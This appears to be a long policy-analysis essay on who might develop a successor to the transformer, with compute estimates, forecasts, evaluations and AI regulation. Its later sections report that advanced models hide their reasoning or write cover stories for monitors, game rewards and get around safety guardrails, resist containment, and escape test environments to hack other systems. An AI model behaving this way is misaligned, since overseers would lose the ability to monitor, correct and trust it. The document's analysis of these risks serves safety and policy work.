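Alexander's account also gives outsiders a chance to build a new paradigm first. If the leading labs won't commit to a new method until language models stop improving, an outsider can work on it until then. That could be years, now that pretraining loss is falling faster. This would be plenty of time for a team that needed ten H100s, but it would be little use to an outsider whose method needed 10^26 FLOP and who couldn't raise the money.

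### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, answered Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He mainly objects that weak versions of a technology come before strong ones. People will build a crude version of the brain's algorithm before an efficient one, and will use a great deal of compute to make it work. He expects someone to use a much larger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Whoever has the cluster would then succeed first.

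He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. He says one could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get from there to today's models. Chess and Go programs also took many years to go from ordinary human ability to surpassing the best players. He estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute, and he guesses that progress in other fields will be slower than in Go.

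Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 such parts, an AI with a few of them might already be noticeable, though clumsy or very expensive to run, and the rest could take years to find. Someone else replied that copying is different from evolving. Engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

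Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. He thinks the early stage will go mostly unnoticed, because nobody will care about the system until it can do something that language models can't. He expects it to be nearly finished by then.

Greenblatt suggested that developers could speed up the early stages by combining the new method with imitation, for example by adding 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data. This would favour the leading labs, which have the data and the chips. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would do more harm than good. Pretraining teaches a language model to repeat what it sees, but a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. He expects that a brain module that made people repeat whatever they heard would hinder their understanding. Greenblatt replied that the brain doesn't need to use imitation for his suggestion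 to work, as long as developers find some way to get value from the data.

Byrnes compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. The comparison doesn't help his case for a small team. Greenblatt pointed out that it suggests language models will already be doing a large share of human work when a new method overtakes them, and that this will take a year or two and vast computing resources. AlphaGo also came from a Google laboratory.

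Other commenters questioned the premise. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. He also quoted Millidge, who has worked as a neuroscientist, as saying that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. Someone replied that all the alternatives may share the same limit because they follow the same overall approach. That seems right, since nobody has tested a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes has in mind.

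Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a larger group has powerful AI. He would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. This estimate doesn't cover every scenario Byrnes has in mind, because Byrnes allows up to two years for the same step. Greenblatt could consistently give a higher probability to a small team succeeding more slowly.

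During the exchange, Byrnes asked what progress in language-model algorithms had consisted of. He later answered in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Using the work of Gundlach and colleagues, he concludes that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to a factor of ten at most. He takes this as mild evidence that researchers get close to the best version of a method quickly, without thousands of person-years of small improvements.

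Byrnes checked his conclusion against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5 and engineering by 2.5. He argues that a brain-like method wouldn't need the better data, and that developers could test changes quickly because each run would be so small.

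### How much compute the new method needs

Gundlach and colleagues conclude from the transformer that the largest gains go to the developers with the most compute. Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same results, that a method can mature quickly, because gains since the transformer have been small. Both can be right about language models. Their conclusions imply different winners only because Byrnes assumes that the next method will need very little compute.

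Greenblatt suggested that early brain-like systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. A comment in the same discussion estimates that a lifetime of learning takes roughly 3×10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $200,000 at 2025 prices. The table uses the same price per FLOP for every run. It also gives the number of H100s that could finish each run in about 12 days at constant peak speed, which they don't reach in practice.

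| Training run | FLOP | H100s | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper figure for a human-level system | 2×10^22 | 20 | $13,000 |
| One human lifetime of learning | 3×10^23 | 300 | $200,000 |
| Median innovation in 2028, on Barnett's trend | 10^24 | 1,000 | $670,000 |
| Large language model of 2025 | 10^26 | 100,000 | $67 million |
| Greenblatt's crude early version | 3×10^26 | 300,000 | $200 million |

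The estimates at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of 15,000. If the true figure is near the top, a university group could find the method and build it. A leading lab could use its extra chips to build a stronger version, but only after it knew what to build. If the true figure is near the bottom, a university group might still find the method, but it would need a rich partner to build it.

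Unlike a university group, the new labs could afford any single run in the table. AMI Labs could pay for Greenblatt's crude version with about a fifth of the money it has raised, but it couldn't afford dozens of attempts. By outside estimates, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 alone cost about five times what AMI Labs has raised, so OpenAI could survive many mistakes that would ruin a new lab.

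AI's history has one clear case of a small outsider both finding and building a new paradigm. Toronto researchers needed only two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet at full scale, because the best vision systems of 2012 used so little compute. The transformer came from a large company, and only companies with a great deal of money could build it at full scale. Mamba came from university researchers, but Google DeepMind soon had a comparable architecture.

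The AlexNet pattern is the less likely one because no working system supports Byrnes's low figure, but it isn't negligible, even if the first version is wasteful. Excluding hardware and data, his nanochat breakdown implies that the original GPT-2 was about 12 times less efficient than it needed to be. Twelve times Byrnes's figure is 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $160,000. A small company could pay that without raising more money.

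Cheap compute wouldn't guarantee that an outsider wins. Byrnes allows up to two years between a brain-like system becoming clearly important and becoming superintelligent. Google matched the first reasoning model in six months and ChatGPT in at most 28 months. If the outsider publishes its method early, as Byrnes expects researchers on new paradigms to do, a leading lab could overtake it within those two years. But if the step to superintelligence takes only a few weeks, or the outsider keeps its method secret, a leading lab would have to catch up faster than any lab has before.

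## What experts and forecasters expect of the current approach

How long an outsider could work without competition from the leading labs depends partly on how long today's methods keep improving. In early 2025 most researchers who answered a large survey doubted that these methods would lead to AGI. Forecasters mostly expect the transformer to remain the dominant architecture in the near term, which could happen even if today's methods never lead to AGI. Hardly anyone has given probabilities for who would find a successor.

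### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey behind AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents. 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning while 31% chose robots and other systems with bodies. If the share who chose AGI was between these, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people. None of the 24 researchers on the panel worked at a leading lab, though Peter Norvig of Google contributed to the chapter on AGI.

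Academics who can't afford large training runs may hope that a cheaper approach will win. Company heads have the opposite bias, because predictions that AGI is near help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power. At about the same time, according to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were coming into view, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AGI could arrive as early as 2026.

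The survey is also old for this field, since the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026 and before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Some of its opinions now look outdated. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the study, says that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". Of the respondents who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. Language models have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The report's criticism that AI systems cannot learn continuously still holds.

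Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach. Someone thinking of pretraining could reasonably have answered that scaling it would not be enough, and OpenAI had just added a long stage of reinforcement learning to produce o1. The 76% figure is decent evidence that researchers thought something was missing, but no evidence that the leading labs would be unable to supply it.

### Newer surveys

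Later surveys have asked more about dates than about methods. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported the first results from a panel of AI experts who regularly answer new questions. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly over fifteen years, and AI met the condition within about a year.

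The panel's forecast on another measure also looks too low. In April and May 2026 it forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

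The same experts put AGI decades away. They used a demanding definition: a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record at prediction, expected it in 2047. These dates are weak evidence about whether the field needs a new paradigm, because someone could choose 2050 expecting today's methods either to stall or to improve gradually for a quarter of a century.

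### Frankle's wager with Rush

Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like model" would still be the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, took the other side.

By October 2022, Rush already expected to lose his bet against the transformer, he told Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. He had concluded that nothing important about its core had changed since 2017. He said that companies training very large models avoid big changes because they have to plan years ahead. He expected chip designers to then build hardware to suit the transformer, making alternatives harder to try. He had made the bet out of optimism about science, because he liked the idea that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a small laboratory, could find something radically new.

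He expects to lose because nobody wants to risk a large training run on a new design, even if it is better than the transformer. Passing over a better design for that reason would be a deliberate choice, whereas Kasper failed to see what mattered in Canon's machine.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle will almost certainly win if the judges read "Transformer-like" broadly. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a 2025 review by Fichtl and colleagues that found no model without a transformer among the top ten on major benchmarks, though the leading labs keep the layouts of their largest models private. The wager's terms also leave some room for argument. A comment on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that copies the wager, reports Rush's view that a mixture of experts counts as long as each expert is a transformer. Hybrids are harder to classify, and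 a strict judge might not call Jamba, which is mostly Mamba layers, a transformer.

### Prediction markets

On Manifold, people bet play money on the answers to questions, and the price works as a probability. In April 2026, traders gave Frankle's side a 64% chance. Metaculus, which averages its users' estimates, has nearly the same question. In October 2024, 13 forecasters there put the chance at 72%, and by November 2025, 19 forecasters put it at 98%.

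Forecasts of the first AGI depend heavily on how broad a category the question uses. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. That market counts a model as a transformer only if attention does most of the work of passing information between tokens, so a hybrid like Jamba would not count. On Metaculus, 267 forecasters gave a median of 95% in November 2024 to Matthew Barnett's broader question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Most of them evidently expect any successor to the transformer to be another kind of deep network. A leading lab's experience would still help in that case, though it might not be enough to find the new design first.

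None of these questions covers every kind of new paradigm. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a design, by the end of 2026, that is meaningfully different from today's transformer, significantly better in some important respect, and about equal on most tasks. The price was 28% in May. When a trader asked whether continual learning would count, the market's creator answered that it was mostly a separate matter, so the market could resolve No even if continual learning arrived.

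### Estimating the wait from a method's age

Scott Alexander's estimate uses only the age of a method. The rule is Lindy's law: the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on. If we have no reason to think that we are near the beginning or the end of a method's life, the fraction of that life already over, u, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A method that is s years old will last s/u years in total. It lasts at least t more years if s/u is at least s + t, which means that u is at most s/(s + t). So

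P(at least t more years) = s / (s + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives it a 50% chance (9/18) of lasting nine more years, which is the median wait for a successor. The chance of a successor within three years is 25% (1 − 9/12), and the chance that the transformer lasts another 27 years or more is also 25% (9/36). Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, which makes it 16 years old. By the same rule, the median wait for something equally important is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within 16/3 years, a little over five.

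Astral Codex Ten uses these figures to argue that people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm should still allow a 25% chance that the paradigm arrives in the next three to five years.

The answer varies enormously with what counts as the paradigm. The starting years below are Alexander's, except for GPT-3.

| What a successor would have to replace | Start | Age in 2026 (years) | Years until a 25% chance of a successor | Median wait (years) | Chance within three years |
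|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | 59 | 20 | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16 | 16% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Very large language models (GPT-3) | 2020 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 1.3 | 4 | 43% |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 60% |

The rule predicts earlier successors for rows lower in the table, but those successors would change less. A change as big as reasoning models is likely soon, and Google needed only about six months to match the last one. A change as big as deep learning would threaten the leading labs far more, but under the rule it has only a 16% chance of happening within three years.

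The rule could also count accumulated research effort instead of calendar years. Far more people now work on AI than in 2017, and Alexander expects growth in research, including research by AI systems, to bring the next paradigm sooner than the calendar-year rule predicts, so he treats that rule as an upper bound on the wait. In a hypothetical case where research effort has doubled every two years since 2017 and continues to do so, measuring s and t in accumulated effort cuts the median wait from nine years to about two. But new ideas may get harder to find as a field matures. Alexander argues that these two effects have tended to cancel out in practice, which would justify counting in years.

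The start of a paradigm is much easier to recognize afterwards. Rush told Potts that the transformer was obviously useful for translation right away, but that he couldn't have foreseen its importance to the rest of machine learning. The transformer's successor may already be in a published paper that looks like a modest improvement on one kind of task. If so, the next paradigm has already started, and people using the rule today are still estimating how long it will take to arrive.

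### Comparing the rule with the forecasts

The rule gives a rough baseline for a forecaster who knows only the transformer's age, counted from its publication in June 2017. The table includes one more market, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which had only five traders. All the figures are chances that the transformer keeps its place.

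| Forecast | Forecasters | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| will_aldred and elifland, October 2024, for January 2027 | 72% | 77% |
| Metaculus, November 2025, for January 2027 | 98% | 88% |
| Manifold, February 2026, for the end of 2027 | 84% | 82% |
| Manifold, April 2026, for January 2027 | 64% | 93% |

Two of the forecasts are close to the baseline. By late 2025, Metaculus users were more confident than the rule implied, probably because they could see that no rival was close. The price of 64% is better explained by traders' worry about how the judges would treat hybrids than by an expectation that something would replace the transformer within nine months. Thin trading may also have contributed.

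Forecasters trust deep learning far more than its age alone would justify. It was about 14 years old when they gave it 95%, and the rule gives that figure only if AGI arrives within about nine months, so they must have had other reasons. Alexander's reason is that the human brain is a neural network, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate how it learns. LeCun also expects the first AGI to use deep learning, but not language models. Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

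There are too few past forecasts to test the rule properly. In July 2020 Metaculus opened a question on whether designs derived from the transformer would still lead language modelling in December 2025. The rule would have given them a 37% chance, and they did still lead. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) was 94% shortly before the question closed. In October 2022 the rule would have given Frankle's side of the wager a 56% chance. The rule makes outcomes like these unsurprising, but they also fit Rush's idea that large investments protect the design they were made for.

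### Who would find the successor

The formula uses only a method's age and a length of time, so it can't estimate whether a leading lab or an outsider will find the successor. It gives the transformer a 25% chance of being replaced within three years. The chance that an outsider makes the discovery in that period would be 12.5% if outsiders had an even chance of finding the successor first, and 2.5% if they had a one in ten chance. Alexander expects the leading labs to adopt a new paradigm quickly, but he bases this on a separate argument about their data centres.

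People at the leading labs expect more discoveries. Dubach quotes Altman telling students that he would bet on a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, and Hassabis has given roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing. These are reasons to look for a successor to the current approach, but neither man has given odds that his own company will find it.

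The closest thing to a survey on this question is a 2026 poll by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy research organisation. Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. In the poll, 46% of the experts expected that only a few actors would still be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects scaling to keep working and stay expensive, and the second expects breakthroughs that make advanced models smaller and cheaper.

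If that is right, many of these experts expect the leading labs to lose their advantage in computing power. But almost 70% of respondents to the same poll expected those labs to be the most powerful nonstate actors in 2035, so at least some must expect that ability to spread without the labs losing their position. That could happen if a leading lab found the cheaper method itself and dozens of others copied it.

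## Where dangerous capabilities would first appear

Without reliable estimates of who will find the next paradigm, planning for its risks means considering several cases. A leading lab could find it, or could buy or copy it from an outsider. A well-funded new lab could find it and develop it to full capability on its own. Somebody could also publish a method cheap enough for thousands of people to use. Who first sees a dangerous system, and how much time and skill they have to deal with it, would differ in each case.

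### Tests made for language models

Developers test for abilities that could cause large-scale death or damage, such as helping to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or deceiving the people in charge. The usual tests were developed for language models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested its model Inkling before releasing it in July. Staff checked what Inkling knew about weapons and cyberattacks, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Four outside organisations tested it for rule-breaking, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous knowledge, and scheming or sabotage. Staff also retrained copies to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyberattack tests on them, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safety training.

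These tests suited Inkling, which is an ordinary transformer according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Some would suit almost any AI. For example, a test of whether a system breaks into a simulated computer network will work on anything that can operate a computer. But a written virology exam works only on a system that can read, so one that had learned from video or its own trial and error might fail the exam and still be able to learn virology.

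Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that a system that keeps learning may later work out something it did not understand during testing. If a model with frozen weights fails when testers ask for a plan to produce a nerve agent, it will keep failing unless somebody retrains it or gives it better tools. A system that learns in use could fail the same test, then pass after reading chemistry papers for two weeks.

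Thinking Machines' retraining test suggests a partial remedy. Testers could let the new system study a dangerous subject, then test it after a day, a week and a month to see how fast it improves. But this would teach the system a dangerous skill, and testers would still have to guess how long an attacker would wait.

Developers also monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. A system of the kind LeCun is building, which predicts lists of numbers, might have no written reasoning at all. Researchers would then depend on interpretability, which means decoding a network's internal activity, and would have to redo much of that work for the new network. Experts who reviewed companies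 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) argued that "detection is not prevention" and so doubted that these two methods are enough even for today's models.

### Values learned from human text

Marblestone's point that models pick up roughly ordinary values from human writing matters more here than any single test. He told Transformer that the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by selling models trained on human text instead of systems that start with a blank slate. He thinks AI based more closely on neuroscience might be pretty dangerous. A system that learns only from rewards has whatever values its designers managed to put into the reward, and it is hard to write a reward that covers everything that matters in running a hospital.

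Byrnes also expects a sudden jump in the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making an AI want what its developers intend. He thinks brain-like systems will be much more prone to scheming and deception than any language model. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Byrnes doubts this will help with the new paradigm, because by the time its systems are good enough to contribute, inventing superintelligence will be the easier task. He wants the safety work done while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant.

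Nobody has a brain-like system to test his prediction on, but the current paradigm provides some evidence. Mills reports that as models improve through reinforcement learning, they also get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. These models all started by learning from human text. So imitation gives a developer a better starting point, as Marblestone argues, but long training on rewards can still lead to bad behaviour.

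### A leading lab finds it

Anthropic and OpenAI already have models that almost nobody outside the companies can examine. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and people worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical of the staff.

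If a leading lab found a new paradigm, its own researchers would notice first. Outsiders might get a hint from the system's output. For example, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased research version of Claude. A result like that shows the public that a strong model exists but reveals little about how it works.

Governments have mostly stepped in around the time of release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess the model. The Commerce Department had earlier ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. If a lab used a new kind of system only for its own research, there would be no release to delay, and any warning to officials would depend on the lab choosing to tell them.

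The lab's staff would at least have experience. Leading labs employ testing specialists, publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators. But the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff wide access to a model. The institute also finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

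These incidents involved the type of model the labs know best. A lab that has trouble containing a language model will probably have more trouble with a system whose behavior its staff have not yet learned.

A language model might also find the new method for the lab. Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model might solve continual learning by doing the research itself, though he doesn't expect this soon. Others expect automated researchers within a year or two.

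### A leading lab buys or copies it

If a leading lab bought a start-up for its method, the start-up's staff would know about the method first, followed by the buyer. Everyone else would see only the sale, often without knowing the reason for it. Google's purchase of the Toronto researchers' start-up in 2012 was an exception, because their AlexNet model had just won a public contest.

Copying normally gives more warning, because the leading labs need a paper or a product to copy. Outside testers could examine the original while the labs built their own versions, which has taken between three and 28 months in the past. In only a few months, testers could learn how the new kind of system behaves but would have little time to develop good tests for it.

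The bigger danger is that several labs would build the new system at once, each afraid of being last. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach their danger limits, and some now say a pause would depend on what competitors do. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. A newcomer with a better method is the competitor least likely to have agreed to such terms. However, Anthropic told Mills that it had recently delayed pretraining a model to allow for more security.

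The leading labs would have their usual testers and secure computers, but the people who understood the new system might still work for the outside company. Buying that company would bring in most of them, but it would not retrieve every copy of the code or erase what former employees remembered. A leading lab could guard its own version well while an earlier one remained on someone else's less secure server.

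### A new lab builds it

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, is the clearest example of a new lab that could develop a method without outsiders knowing. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its funding at $7 billion, more than twice what it had raised by the spring of 2025. SSI also has access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It published no research for two years, and its website long held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

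Investors would probably be the first outsiders to notice. In August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in SSI, announced that he had access to a new model. He didn't name it, but he called it the most important release of the year. The same day, an AI news writer passed on an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. 机器之心 thought the clues pointed to SSI, Sutskever's company. Globes expected the model to be a language model, and the existing tests would mostly work on one. A government would get little warning from posts like these, because it would learn only that an investor was excited.

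SSI's way of working may have some advantages, since the company says it wants to advance safety and capability together and it avoids racing competitors to release products. Byrnes thinks a developer could deliberately slow down only if it kept its algorithms secret and was far ahead, and he expects this to gain months at best. But this secrecy would also stop outsiders from checking whether the developer had used the extra time for safety.

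Thinking Machines has published much more. Its tests were sensible, and it has promised a fuller framework covering evaluations, access, and when to stop a release. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card for the company's Inkling model much shorter than those US labs usually publish. Inkling was also an easy case because it was well behind the best models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult multi-subject test, it scored 30% without tools, and Claude Fable 5 scored 53%. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download equally strong or stronger models. The developer of the first powerful system of a new kind couldn't make this argument, because no comparable system would be available to download.

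The best-known outside grading, the Future of Life Institute's July index, does not cover the new labs. It grades nine companies: Anthropic (C+), OpenAI and Google DeepMind (C), Meta (D+), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (D−), and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (F). The institute chose them mainly for their continued investment and the strength of their released models on a public leaderboard from April. A lab that has released no model does not appear on the leaderboard, however advanced its private work. The institute plans to add companies as the field changes.

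*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. It covers the twelve companies that wrote one after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so a company can avoid being scored by not writing one. For smaller developers, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* points to a draft framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which METR offers only as an illustration.

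Coverage would bring some scrutiny but would not guarantee safety. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks, and three of the nine failed overall. The institute says it cannot judge how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this information. A new lab with a valuable method and a few dozen staff would be an attractive target for thieves, and outsiders would know even less about its defences.

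### Anyone can build it

Byrnes expects the key ideas to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results online. He thinks that once people know how to build the new kind of system, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. This estimate depends on his view that training will need very little compute. If early versions instead need a large data centre, only a few companies could build them, even if the method is public.

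Specialists in the relevant subfield could notice such a method years before it worked well, though Byrnes expects almost everyone else to ignore it until it is nearly finished. He allows at most two years from that point to superintelligence, and the step could take almost no time if it happened within a single training run. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has sold a product based on the method, or perhaps even used it much internally, because a developer with low computing costs would have little need for revenue and its engineers would be better employed improving the system. If so, checks at release would come too late.

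Outsiders might also misread the early signs. Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models presents the work as good for safety, using words such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere. So campaigners who want to slow down language models may end up supporting the research he considers most dangerous.

Security would do little once the training method was public. Thinking Machines recommends releasing a strong model in stages, first to people who defend computer systems, then to a wider group the company can monitor, and only later as weights that anyone can download. This works because the company holds the weights and can stop at any stage. A paper that explains how to train a cheap system would remove that control, and each reader would decide how much testing to do.

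Publishing a new method gives safety researchers something to study. Byrnes expects the final steps to go even faster if word gets out, but he also sees a problem with secrecy, which would prevent public evaluation of the risks. He thinks safety researchers can already prepare by studying the brain, because he expects the future system to work in a similar way.

### A new method mixed with language models

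Greenblatt expects a more gradual change, because developers could combine an early, weak version of the new method with language models. Its gains would then appear in trends people already follow. He estimates the transition would take roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade.

If he is right, most of the problems above become smaller. The first dangerous abilities would appear in a system that could still read an exam question and write out at least some of its reasoning. Testers could compare each version with the last, and the system would start with the rough sense of normal behaviour that Marblestone describes. Customers would also notice strange behaviour and complain.

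AI's recent history supports Greenblatt here, since reinforcement learning was once a rival to language models and is now a stage in their training. Even if Byrnes is right that imitation would hinder a finished brain-like system, developers might combine the two approaches for a while, because a crude hybrid that sells is better for them than a purer system that can't do anything useful yet.

As the method improved, each version could rely more on its own experience and less on human text, and its behaviour could differ increasingly from what early tests found. No single release would look like the start of a new paradigm, so developers might keep using the old tests after they had stopped working.

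A hybrid would not have to come from a leading lab either. Inkling's weights are free to download under a licence that allows changes, and a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B300 chips. Retraining the model would take more hardware, but a new lab with a billion dollars could afford it. An outsider with a promising method could therefore start from a capable language model that someone else had paid to train.

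## How rules written around today's leading labs would apply

Rules on advanced AI mostly apply when a company trains with a very large amount of compute, releases a model, earns a lot of money or signs an agreement. A lab working on a new method could go a long time without doing any of these, though how long depends on the wording of each rule.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two sets of duties for general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Anyone who puts one on the EU market has to document it, inform the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If the model carries what the Act calls "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

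The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which they usually know in advance. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider test results, the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and its number of users. This suits a new paradigm much better than a compute threshold alone. For example, the Commission could designate a model that learned while in use, partly because of how it learned, even if its training had used less compute than the threshold.

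But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. Another clause exempts research and testing before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers are arguing about how far this exemption goes, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. One could argue that a test becomes a real-world one when it reaches a stranger's computer, although the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind. If the exemption is as wide as those lawyers think, the Commission can't designate a system that a lab keeps to itself.

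Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. These criteria fit today's products but might not fit a system that had learned to run laboratory equipment and produced no text. To classify such a system as general-purpose, the Commission would have to argue from the Act's broader definition.

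Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with no revenue could therefore be fined at most €15 million.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its full text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a run, so the law can apply before the model exists.

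A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who raise concerns. When it deploys a model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions.

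The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments at each release, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The law's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, also applies only to them. A company with a 10^26-FLOP model and no revenue would have legal duties but would not face this penalty for neglecting them.

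SB 53 also counts a model as a foundation model only if it has general abilities, adapts to many tasks and was trained "on a broad data set". A system that learned entirely from its own experience, as David Silver proposes, might meet only the first two conditions. A court could decide that a long stream of experience is a data set, but the developer could reasonably argue that it isn't.

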